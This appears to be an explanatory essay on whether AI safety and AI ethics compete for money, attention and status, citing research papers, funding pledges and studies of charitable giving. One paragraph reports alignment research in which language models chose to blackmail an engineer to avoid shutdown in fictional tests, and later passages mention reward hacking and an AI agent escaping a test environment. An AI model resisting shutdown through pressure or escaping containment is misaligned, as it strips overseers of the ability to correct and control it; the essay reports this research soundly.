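# Money and attention for AI safety and AI ethics, and what they show about competition between the two

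## The two fields and the claim that they compete

AI safety and AI ethics are fields of research and advocacy concerned with how artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people and how to prevent that harm. AI safety aims mainly to prevent catastrophic or extinction-level harm from advanced AI, such as a system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. AI ethics mainly addresses unfairness, rights violations, lack of accountability and other harms from AI systems in use. Examples include a hiring tool that marks down Black applicants and an automated decision that the person affected cannot appeal.

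Researchers in both fields complain that society invests too little in preventing harm from AI, yet many of them treat the other field as a rival. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a continuing struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention. The most familiar complaint is the distraction claim, which holds that attention to catastrophic AI risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites examples such as a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Häggström also expected to find the reverse complaint, that attention to present harms distracts from catastrophic risk, but found very little of it.

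Häggström is a mathematician whose sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, so that reading of the literature needs a check. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model sort about 3,500 papers by how each treats the other field, and corrected a sample by hand. About 1.5 percent of the ethics papers rejected the other field's outlook outright, compared with 0.3 percent of the safety papers. These figures support the asymmetry, but they also suggest that open hostility is rare, at least in research papers. More than 95 percent of the papers did not engage with the other field in any depth.

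### A project from each field

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the role of hiring manager. They took about 6,000 real American job postings and invented pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs, and a gap in interview rates between the two groups could come only from the names.

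The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, a wider gap than the 1.6 points that economists had found in a field experiment at 108 large American firms. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Gao and colleagues count a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

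The safety project comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding from the year before that models from several companies sometimes chose plainly harmful acts in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training a model on cases much like the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misconduct on the test to about zero. Safety researchers worry that a more capable system with real access to a company's computers might actually blackmail someone.

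The two projects are very similar as research. Both teams gave language models invented situations and counted the bad answers. One team was concerned with unfair rejections, and the other with a machine turning on the people in charge of it.

### Disputed labels

Neither field's name is neutral. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing doesn't threaten the safety of the people it affects. They add that "ethics" is also misleading, because concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position. The older labels "near-term" and "long-term" now fit even less well, because bias will remain a problem for a long time and many people in AI safety now expect the dangers they fear within years. Many people also fit neither camp, such as open-source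 developers and enthusiasts who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

The number of papers in each field depends on how researchers define safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using a narrow definition of safety that excluded general work on reliability, Silva counted 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched many of the same conferences with a broader definition and found almost equal numbers, with 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two. The choice of conferences explains some of the difference, but Silva also compared the two classifications and found that the broader one includes robustness and explainability in safety.

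Even within the narrow definition, a paper's topic is a poor guide to its field. Only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three quarters studied how models work inside, how to break their safeguards or how to train them to behave. A method for reading a model's internal workings might one day reveal either scheming or prejudice. The definitions above therefore classify a body of work by its main aim. They imply nothing about whether the work is ethical or makes anyone safer, and they are harder to apply to grants, which often serve several aims.

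The two labels also describe work better than people. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers without using the two labels, asking instead whether their work was mainly technical, sociotechnical (concerned with technology in its social setting), normative or about governance.

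### Origins, and why the comparison starts about 2015

AI safety began largely as philosophy. Roytburg and Miller trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans could destroy humanity unless its makers first learned how to give it the right goals. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers turned such worries into a technical programme with the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of the five problems it described was "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its stated objective while defeating the purpose behind it. Many of the field's members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

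AI ethics has roots in computer science, law and the social study of technology, and it grew through evidence that systems already in use, including face-analysis software, medical algorithms and search engines, were discriminating. Its researchers began to organise in December 2014, with a one-day workshop at a large machine-learning conference in Montreal. The workshop's announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cites a 2014 White House report warning that decisions informed by big data could discriminate even where nobody intended it. The subject was still so new that one attendee, blogging four days later, was "super excited that this workshop happened at all" (mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, 2014).

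Large gifts for AI safety began within weeks. In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). By July the institute had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million, under a programme that Kumar (2015) called "first-of-its-kind" in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, was already complaining about a different kind of distraction. He said the scenario in the *Terminator* films "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

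Both fields have precursors in the ethics of technology and in safety engineering, but Bo and colleagues date their formal organisation from the mid-2010s. Before about 2015, one side had too little money and the other was not organised enough for a comparison to mean much. By February 2018, fairness researchers had a conference, now known as ACM FAccT, with more than 450 people expected at its first meeting in New York.

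### Money, attention and status

Arguments about rivalry between the fields often conflate three things, the simplest of which is competition for money. If a foundation has one grant left for work on AI and society, it can fund a team that audits hiring software or a team that tests whether models sabotage their users, but not both.

Competition for attention is less strict than competition for money. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and heavy press coverage. Other researchers then objected that it put disproportionate attention on speculative risks and disregarded harms that AI companies were already causing, as Bristow and colleagues recount. A journalist who spends the day on the letter has less time for a story about biased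 software. But if the journalist calls the critics for comment, the article covers both fields, whereas the foundation's last grant can go to only one.

Competition for status is rivalry over relative standing, such as being the people whom others treat as the authority on AI's dangers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the examples of disputes over who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and over which conferences and journals confer prestige. One group can gain this kind of standing only if another loses it. If a government chose a safety researcher as its single chief adviser on the dangers of AI, ethics researchers would lose standing even if their grants doubled that year. The word "status" needs some care because it can also be a put-down. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers have seen their concerns dismissed as merely arguments about status.

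People may also disagree about which risks matter most without competing for anything. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told *Rolling Stone* that the prospect of machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He added that these are happening now and need urgent attention. Häggström quotes the whole remark. Silva omits the ending and treats the remark as evidence that AI safety ranks racial harm too low. With or without the ending, Hinton was making a judgement about dangers, which on its own is not evidence that he wanted anyone's funding or prestige.

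### Flows, shares and pools

A flow is the amount of money or attention that reaches a field in a given period, such as one year's grants or one month's news articles. Its level is the absolute amount, and its share is that amount as a fraction of the two fields' combined total. Level and share can move in opposite directions, as they do in Silva's count of conference papers.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
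| AI ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| AI safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Ethics as a share of the two combined | 90% | 49% |

The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, while their share of safety and ethics papers combined fell by almost half. Silva writes of AI safety "overshadowing" AI ethics, which is fair by share. But ethics had its largest year of the six by number of papers, and it rose from 4.6 percent to 6.0 percent of all papers accepted at the conferences. We can't tell from these figures how many ethics papers there would have been if AI safety had never grown, and we would need to know that to judge the distraction claim.

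Whether the two fields compete depends largely on where their money and attention come from. If both draw on a fixed pool, one field's gain is the other's loss. If the pool grows as concern about AI rises, both could gain. In Häggström's account, alarm about one kind of danger makes people take the whole subject of AI's effects more seriously, which brings in new money and attention, and enough of it may spill over to leave the other field better off than before. If the fields draw on separate pools from different sources, a change in one pool doesn't affect the other.

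Early funding looks more like it came from separate pools. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, funded the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. The organisers of the first fairness conference, in 2018, thanked the MacArthur Foundation, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai. No name appears on both lists. But two lists from three years apart are weak evidence about whole fields, and they don't show whether any of these funders considered the other cause and rejected it.

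Whether the two fields compete could also differ for money, attention and status. They could get money from different foundations and still compete for the same front-page coverage. Status is relative, so the amount available is effectively fixed however much money comes in.

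## The case that they compete for a fixed pool

Most people who make the distraction claim assume a fixed pool, though they rarely call it that. Many of the best-known statements of the claim date from 2023, when warnings about extinction reached the front pages. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A month later, the *Nature* editorial compared this talk to a magician's sleight of hand and complained that it left debates about present harms, such as biased decisions on welfare or asylum, "starved of oxygen". In October, Joy Buolamwini, who exposed racial and gender bias in face-analysis software and founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones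 "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Timnit Gebru had made a version of the argument about money before the alarm of 2023. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote in a 2022 essay for *Wired*, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. She pointed to the $704 million that Anthropic had raised the year before, mostly from billionaires close to effective altruism, and to a safety workshop that offered $100,000 in best-paper awards, more than she had seen in any academic discipline.

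Gebru's argument could hold even if safety donors took no money from AI ethics, because they might draw away people instead. A doctoral student who joins a well-funded safety group doesn't spend those years auditing welfare software. Her second complaint, that money given in the name of safety had helped build the language models that were doing harm, is more serious than the charge of distraction but isn't evidence that safety distracts from ethics.

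Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, was more concerned with public debate. In the week that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, she told Fast Company that the alarm was "distracting us from what's real on the ground" (*Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*). She was referring mainly to the power of a handful of corporations to decide which AI systems to build and whom they serve.

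Other critics suspect that the distraction suits those corporations. According to an essay in Scientific American, corporate labs produce reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) observe that the risk of extinction costs companies nothing in the near term. They reason that business carries on if AI stays under control, and that profits no longer matter if it doesn't.

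### How a dramatic risk could take the space

Few of these critics explain how the diversion works. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest account in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and the other three are academics in Montreal.

People who think AI safety and AI ethics compete for a fixed pool point to the limits of institutions. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can think about only so many risks, and funders have to choose. For example, a legislative committee with time for one more AI bill before an election could take up a bill that requires audits of hiring software or one that requires tests of whether new models could help someone build a biological weapon, but not both.

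Nothing so far favours either bill. Richards and colleagues think the risk of extinction tends to win such contests because it is so severe in theory that it distorts people's priorities. They add that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. If a few prominent scientists and newspapers treat extinction as the main question about AI, legislators are likely to follow.

The comparison may also make the losing subject seem less important. According to BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), misinformation and privacy hazards seem inconsequential beside human annihilation. The hiring bill would then lose its place in the queue, and members who once thought it urgent would think it minor.

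Loi and colleagues attribute the competition to expected-value reasoning. Many effective altruists rank causes by multiplying the size of a benefit by the probability of achieving it. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the project is worth 8,000 lives. If we also count a hundred trillion people who might live in the future, it is worth about 100 million, far more than any audit of hiring software could achieve. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present and future risks could in theory be complementary, but argue that this breaks down in practice because the longtermist framework, which gives the far future overwhelming weight, "is designed to override the other".

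This is a good argument about donors who reason that way, but a foundation that funds civil rights work out of a commitment to rights has no reason to make that calculation. The argument explains why some donors would never fund AI ethics, but not why AI ethics would lose the donors it has. Loi and colleagues also cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, and a fellowship it funded that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that AI safety had money and access, but they don't show what AI ethics would have had otherwise.

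Richards and colleagues worry about the content of laws as well as their number. Limits on the open release of AI models might make sense against a system that could escape human control, but they could also hamper efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies. This is a reasonable objection to particular laws, but it doesn't depend on a fixed pool, because a parliament with unlimited time would face the same conflict.

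Richards and colleagues' comparison with asteroids raises a doubt about the mechanism, because it shows that a risk of extinction doesn't come to dominate budgets just by being dramatic. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, and asteroids are a staple of disaster films, yet governments spend relatively little on stopping one. Richards and colleagues approve of this low spending because a strike is unlikely.

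### The same complaint in reverse

Richards and colleagues claim that putting extinction first may impair work on known risks, but that "the converse is not true". If time is the constraint, though, an hour the committee spends on hiring software is also an hour it doesn't spend on biological weapons. Their claim therefore depends on work on today's problems also guarding against later ones. This has some plausibility, since teaching people to resist manipulation by current chatbots could help them resist more capable ones. But Richards and colleagues also expect part of the research associated with extinction risk to bring immediate benefits, which concedes some overlap in the other direction.

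People on the safety side sometimes complain that attention to present harms is displacing attention to larger ones. In *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) wrote that critics wanted to push the question of extinction aside, or into the distant future, in favour of immediate risks. Price and Connelly were objecting to a deliberate proposal, whereas the distraction claim is about a side effect that nobody has to intend.

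Häggström noted that such complaints are rare. This fits the fixed-pool view if AI safety has been winning, because people tend to notice competition when they are losing. Such complaints would also be rare if safety researchers thought that publicity about present harms helped them.

### Public arenas

The idea that problems compete for limited room is much older than the dispute over AI. In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed a "public arenas" model to explain why some harmful conditions become recognised social problems while others, perhaps equally harmful, do not. The arenas are places where people argue about and act on social problems, such as legislatures, courts, newsrooms, foundations and research communities.

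Each arena has a carrying capacity, which is the number of problems it can deal with at once. A newspaper has limited columns, a committee has limited days for hearings, and a foundation has limited staff and money. The number of problems a society recognises therefore depends much more on the capacity of its institutions than on how much harm there is. Drama and novelty help a problem win a place. Success in one arena also spreads to others, because people in each arena watch the others.

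This describes 2023 quite well. Extinction was dramatic, and as a serious political subject it was new to most readers. But Hilgartner and Bosk argued that problems compete with each other for a place, and that rival definitions of the same problem also compete for acceptance. If editors and legislators regard extinction and bias as separate problems, either might push out the other, or something unrelated such as tax reform. If they see one problem called "AI", it may keep its place while the two fields fight over how to define it, which looks more like competition for status than for space.

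*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) also concerns definitions. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare texts by a safety institute, an investor who wants AI to advance faster, and a research institute that focuses on present harms. They argue that each account of AI narrows the policies that people consider viable, and that predictions of doom shift the focus of governance away from present-day measures. The three texts can show how this might happen, but not whether any government acted on them. Oldenburg and Papyshev also credit scholars of present harms, the side said to be losing the competition, with informing a major law, the European Union's AI Act.

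### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists have studied a similar limit in individuals. Elke Weber developed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It holds that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. In early support for the hypothesis, Weber and the psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh each reported that economic worries had displaced concern about climate change during the 2008 recession. COVID-19 allowed a stronger test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry within weeks.

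*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change just as serious as before. The fourth measure was its seriousness for "you and your family", and the average rating fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Belief that humans are changing the climate rose very slightly. Even during lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33 percent chose COVID-19.

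Attention to climate change did fall, however. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 percent in the six months after. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) reported a similar split in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found "limited evidence" for a finite pool of worry. This result carries some extra weight because Weber, a member of the team, had proposed the hypothesis.

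Not all the evidence agrees. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes an analysis of climate tweets from 2019 to 2021, which became less negative and expressed less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. The researchers took this as support for the hypothesis. But the tone of tweets depends on who is tweeting, so it is a weaker measure of worry than asking the same people twice. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on stress and sleep in young people, also cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts, but describes the findings overall as "mixed".

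The finding about attention matters more for the distraction claim, because legislators and editors can neglect a subject the public still worries about. Lost attention might eventually reduce concern too. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes research in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, could make it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. The British survey suggests that a loss of attention has little effect on concern about a threat people already know well. Most people know much less about algorithmic bias than about climate change, so concern about bias may fade more easily.

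### What a limit on attention leaves open

A limit on total attention does not show that AI safety and AI ethics take attention from each other. In the six months from March 2020, about 1.5 percent of the British tweets contained the word "covid", while the share mentioning "climate" fell by about 0.08 percentage points. Even if COVID-19 caused the whole fall, only about a twentieth of its share came from climate change, and the rest came from other topics.

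Climate change still lost more than half of its share, so a small subject can lose much of its attention while contributing very little to a large one's gain. Some of that loss might have happened without the pandemic, because the earlier period included the school climate strikes and public attention to global issues tends to be short-lived, as Jarić (2023) points out.

Front-page coverage of extinction risk in 2023 may have displaced articles about biased software, but it may also have displaced articles about new phones or the war in Ukraine. Likewise, the bill that drops off a committee's agenda could be about fisheries rather than biased software. According to *A Roadmap for Action*, from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, the public doesn't widely understand how the AI industry works against working families, partly because the best-known stories about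 AI concern either existential risk or "technically framed bias". On this view, talk of bias can also distract from what the industry does to working families.

The pandemic is also an imperfect guide to competition between AI safety and AI ethics, because both concern the same technology. That might increase the competition, since an editor who ran a front-page story about AI on Monday may not want another on Tuesday. It might also reduce the competition, since a reporter hired to cover extinction risk from AI now has the contacts and readers for a story about hiring software. AI ethics loses attention only if the first effect is larger.

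## The case that concern about one brings resources to both

Many people who reject the distraction claim think that AI safety and AI ethics share a growing supply of money and attention. An editor who hears from Geoffrey Hinton that AI might wipe out humanity is more likely to wonder what else is wrong with these systems than to conclude that biased hiring software is harmless. The same is true of the donors and legislators who read her newspaper.

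The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose main worry is extinction, argues that worries about AI are usually complements. He reasons that giving people a new reason to fear a technology doesn't normally make them less afraid of its other effects. He accepts that anyone with a limited budget has to choose, and that some fixes for today's systems wouldn't work on more powerful ones. But he thinks most measures against one kind of harm either help with the other or don't affect it.

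Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who works mainly on present harms, once made the distraction argument and has since said he was wrong. He thinks the two camps have often benefited from each other in policy since 2023, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind is stronger evidence than Mowshowitz's opinion because it contradicts his own side's usual complaint.

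A student project, AI Safety Fundamentals' *Are AI Safety and AI Ethics Memetic Rivals?*, tried to test the idea by surveying 82 people. Those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias (a correlation of 0.28). Thinking about safety first did not reduce respondents' concern about bias or their support for research on it, and thinking about bias first did not reduce their concern about safety. The only significant effect was that people who answered the safety questions first gave more support to policies against bias. That could easily be chance, given the small sample and several comparisons. The survey also let people support both causes without having to divide limited money or attention between them.

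### New funders

Alarm could help both fields by bringing in donors who had never funded work on AI. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI, including projects on equity, democracy and human rights. US Vice President Kamala Harris announced the pledge while visiting Britain for the AI Safety Summit, which centred on catastrophic risk (Beasley, 2023, *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*). The Omidyar Network, one of the funders, spoke of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms" in *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*.

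The foundations used the summit as an occasion to announce money for AI ethics, but it may not have been their reason for spending it. According to Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, the members committed to "leveraging and aligning grantmaking". That could include grants they would have made anyway, and Beasley noted that some of the money was already going out.

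The next large pledge is better evidence of new donors. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* (Cino and Perkins, 2023) lists six of the ten as members of the 2023 pledge. The other four were the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Mellon is best known for supporting the arts and humanities, and Lumina for higher education.

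The growing-pool view predicts that funders like Mellon will arrive, but the founders of Humanity AI gave reasons that had little to do with extinction. They wrote about workers who fear replacement and artists who fear that AI companies will take their work. Even under "security", they gave driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples. Mellon may well have joined because of concern about AI, though not necessarily about catastrophe.

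More money can also attract more applicants. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) invited proposals for $10 million in grants and encouraged applications from groups that "have not typically seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI". A teachers' group or a theatre company might win money that an established AI ethics organisation had hoped for, so that organisation might be no better off even though total funding had grown.

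### Audits, incident reports and liability

Some safeguards could protect people from both present harms and extinction risks. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that these harms have common causes. They helped collect signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction and were answering the complaint that it distracted from present harms.

One cause is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of an algorithm meant to direct medical care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a measure of need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Safety researchers fear the same kind of mistake in a far more capable system, which might pursue a badly chosen goal and resist correction. Another cause is competition, which pushes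 companies to release products before checking them properly.

If the causes overlap, the remedies might too. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, propose several that each field could support for its own reasons. Governments could hire more people who understand AI and fund better ways to measure what it can do. Independent auditors could inspect AI systems, under a public body like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. The law could require developers to disclose their training data and internal test results, and to pay for the damage that unreasonably risky products cause.

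Incident reporting could serve both AI safety and AI ethics. Volunteers already collect public reports of AI failures, but Arnold and Toner want a government-backed system with powers to investigate, as in aviation. The same office could look into a welfare algorithm that wrongly cut off thousands of families and an AI agent that broke out of a test environment. Both cases would fall under the same founding law, reporting form and legal powers.

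Some safety organisations have backed policies from AI ethics. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, endorsed the AI Now Institute's proposals on legal liability and on regulating how companies develop general-purpose models in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. It also supported the human oversight rules in the European Union's proposed AI Act. If legislators adopted such proposals, a safety group's lobbying would have helped AI ethics without any transfer of money between the fields.

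Sharing a law doesn't remove every conflict between AI safety and AI ethics, though. A test for racial bias in hiring needs different data and experts from a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so an audit office with money for only one would have to choose. The two fields would also conflict over some policies, such as the limits on open release that Richards and colleagues criticise.

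### One bill for several problems

A legislative committee with time for only one AI bill can address both hiring software and biological weapons in it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI combined concerns this way. Combining them may also win votes, since one legislator can support mandatory audits to protect civil rights and another to protect national security. Legal scholars call this an "incompletely theorised agreement", meaning that people agree on a rule but not on the reasons for it.

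The student project gives a possible European example. After the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own letter. They doubted the institute's claims about extinction, but their letter may have sped up work on the AI Act, which also covers discrimination. The project doesn't establish how much difference either letter made.

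Campaigners have also begun to combine their demands. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations, wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair" and coordinates work on state, federal and international policy. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

Such cooperation was still rare in Washington in 2024. Arnold and Toner wrote that feuding had prevented a united front, while technology companies lobbied against regulation of any kind and most AI bills in Congress stalled. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* likewise argues that the industry's campaign against regulation threatens both fields more than they threaten each other. If companies block a bill on hiring software, it fails because of their opposition, not because lawmakers chose a bill on biological weapons instead.

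Working together can also lead opponents of one field to oppose the other. Mowshowitz thinks AI ethics has damaged AI safety by making the word "safety" toxic to the Trump administration and many members of Congress. He says that many of them will listen to worries about extinction once someone explains them, but that the association makes it harder to get a hearing. Although he expects people's worries about AI to reinforce each other, he doesn't think this always happens in politics.

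### Is charitable giving fixed?

Economists have studied whether charitable giving in general comes from a fixed pool. Natural disasters are useful for this because they create a sudden new need whose timing doesn't depend on donors' incomes or habits. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) matched the paths of 327 fatal American tornadoes between 2002 and 2017 with the charitable deductions that taxpayers claimed in each ZIP code.

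Deryugina and Marx mainly compared years when a deadly tornado struck elsewhere in the same state with years when none did. They concentrated on places more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, because people whose own homes are damaged may have less to give. Total donations rose by about $2.2 million for each death, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to more than $4 million. If households set aside a fixed sum for charity, a tornado should change where they give but not how much.

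Other charities could still have lost donations while the total rose, so Deryugina and Marx also examined charities' reported income. Charities near the tornadoes received about $740,000 more per death, and those in the areas where the extra donors lived showed no significant loss. An earlier version of their paper ruled out losses to other causes of more than 16 cents for each extra dollar given in response to a tornado. Deryugina and Marx couldn't test for losses among charities in other states.

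*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses day-by-day records of 4.5 million donations by 107,559 British people who used special accounts for charitable giving. It compares donations in the 20 weeks after each of six national appeals with donations at other times. The appeals were made between 2009 and 2014 for victims of disasters and humanitarian crises overseas.

| Recipients | Change over the 20 weeks after an appeal |
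|---|---|
| Charities running the appeal | +71% |
| All other charities combined | About zero |
| Health charities, within that group | −5% |
| Total donations | Almost +7% |

Donations to other charities rose by 10 percent in the first five weeks after a disaster appeal, then fell below their usual level, which cancelled the gain. Data from the first month alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that other charities benefited overall. The early rise occurred only among people who gave to disaster appeals at some point, so the appeals don't seem to have made the wider public more generous.

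The result for health charities matters most for the distraction claim. A particular cause can lose money even when total giving rises and other causes as a group lose nothing. AI ethics could lose money this way if donors who give to AI safety feel they have done their part on AI.

Even if both fields receive more, donors may treat them as substitutes. Scharf and colleagues show why with a model in which people get satisfaction from giving and an appeal makes gifts to one charity more satisfying. The other charity loses money only if donors' readiness to swap one charity for the other (σ) is greater than the responsiveness of giving as a whole (the absolute value of γ). Suppose two charities each receive £100, and then an appeal by one raises total giving from £200 to £290 and that charity's share from 50 to 59 percent. The other charity now receives £119, although its share has fallen to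 41 percent.

Other studies give less support to the growing-pool view. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent in the six weeks after foreign disasters, while political donations fell by 18.8 percent. Six weeks may be too short to tell whether those political donations were lost or only delayed. The University of Bristol's *Why We Give to Charities and When* reports that donations in Britain moved towards hospitals and hospices and away from unrelated causes during the COVID-19 pandemic.

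Deryugina and Marx acknowledge that many laboratory experiments have found that a chance to give to one charity reduces gifts to others. They quote a 2019 review that called the evidence on whether total giving is fixed "decidedly mixed". Their own study and *Lift and Shift* are strong evidence against a completely fixed pool, but how much one cause loses when people give to another seems to depend on the causes involved.

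### Foundation budgets

These studies mainly concern individual donors, but foundations provide much of the money for AI safety and AI ethics, and they often set their budgets a year or more ahead. Suppose a foundation has allotted $10 million to its technology programme for next year, and a warning about extinction persuades the programme's director to fund tests for dangerous capabilities. The money for those tests must come from that $10 million. If it would otherwise have gone to a group that audits welfare software, the displacement rate is 100 percent.

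Among households, the British donors are the closest parallel to a programme director with a budget, because they had already put money into accounts that could only be used for charity. Their total giving still rose after an appeal. But they could spend their balance sooner or pay in more the following month, while a programme director would usually need the board's approval to exceed the budget.

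Over several years, a foundation has more freedom to increase spending from its endowment or move money to AI from another programme. If it takes $5 million from housing and divides it between AI safety and AI ethics, both fields gain even though its total budget hasn't changed. Humanity AI may work partly this way, since its members plan to make grants "across their respective grantmaking portfolios". An arts foundation could pay for work on AI and copyright from its existing arts budget, which would be new money for AI ethics but not for charity as a whole.

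Multi-year grants can also delay displacement. A foundation that loses interest in AI ethics may still honour a three-year grant, so the field would lose the money only when the grant came up for renewal. Steady funding for AI ethics in the year after a wave of alarm about extinction is therefore weak evidence that the alarm did not harm that funding.

### The growth of AI as a common cause

Both fields could have grown because AI itself became more important, without either helping the other. This is the main weakness of the view that concern about one brings resources to both. As employers, hospitals and schools adopted AI, researchers had more cases of discrimination and error to investigate. Rapid progress in AI also persuaded more people that dangerous systems might arrive soon. The wealth of AI companies could also increase giving to both fields. In *How AI giants will reshape global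 philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

The tornado study largely avoids this problem because the timing of a tornado has nothing to do with how generous people already feel. The timing of warnings about extinction, however, is tied to existing interest in AI. The Center for AI Safety published its statement six months after the release of ChatGPT, when newspapers, legislators and foundations already had many other reasons to pay attention to AI.

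Suppose grants for AI ethics doubled in the two years after that statement. The alarm about extinction helped AI ethics if those grants would otherwise have risen by only half, but did harm if they would otherwise have tripled.

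## The case that they have separate funders but compete for standing

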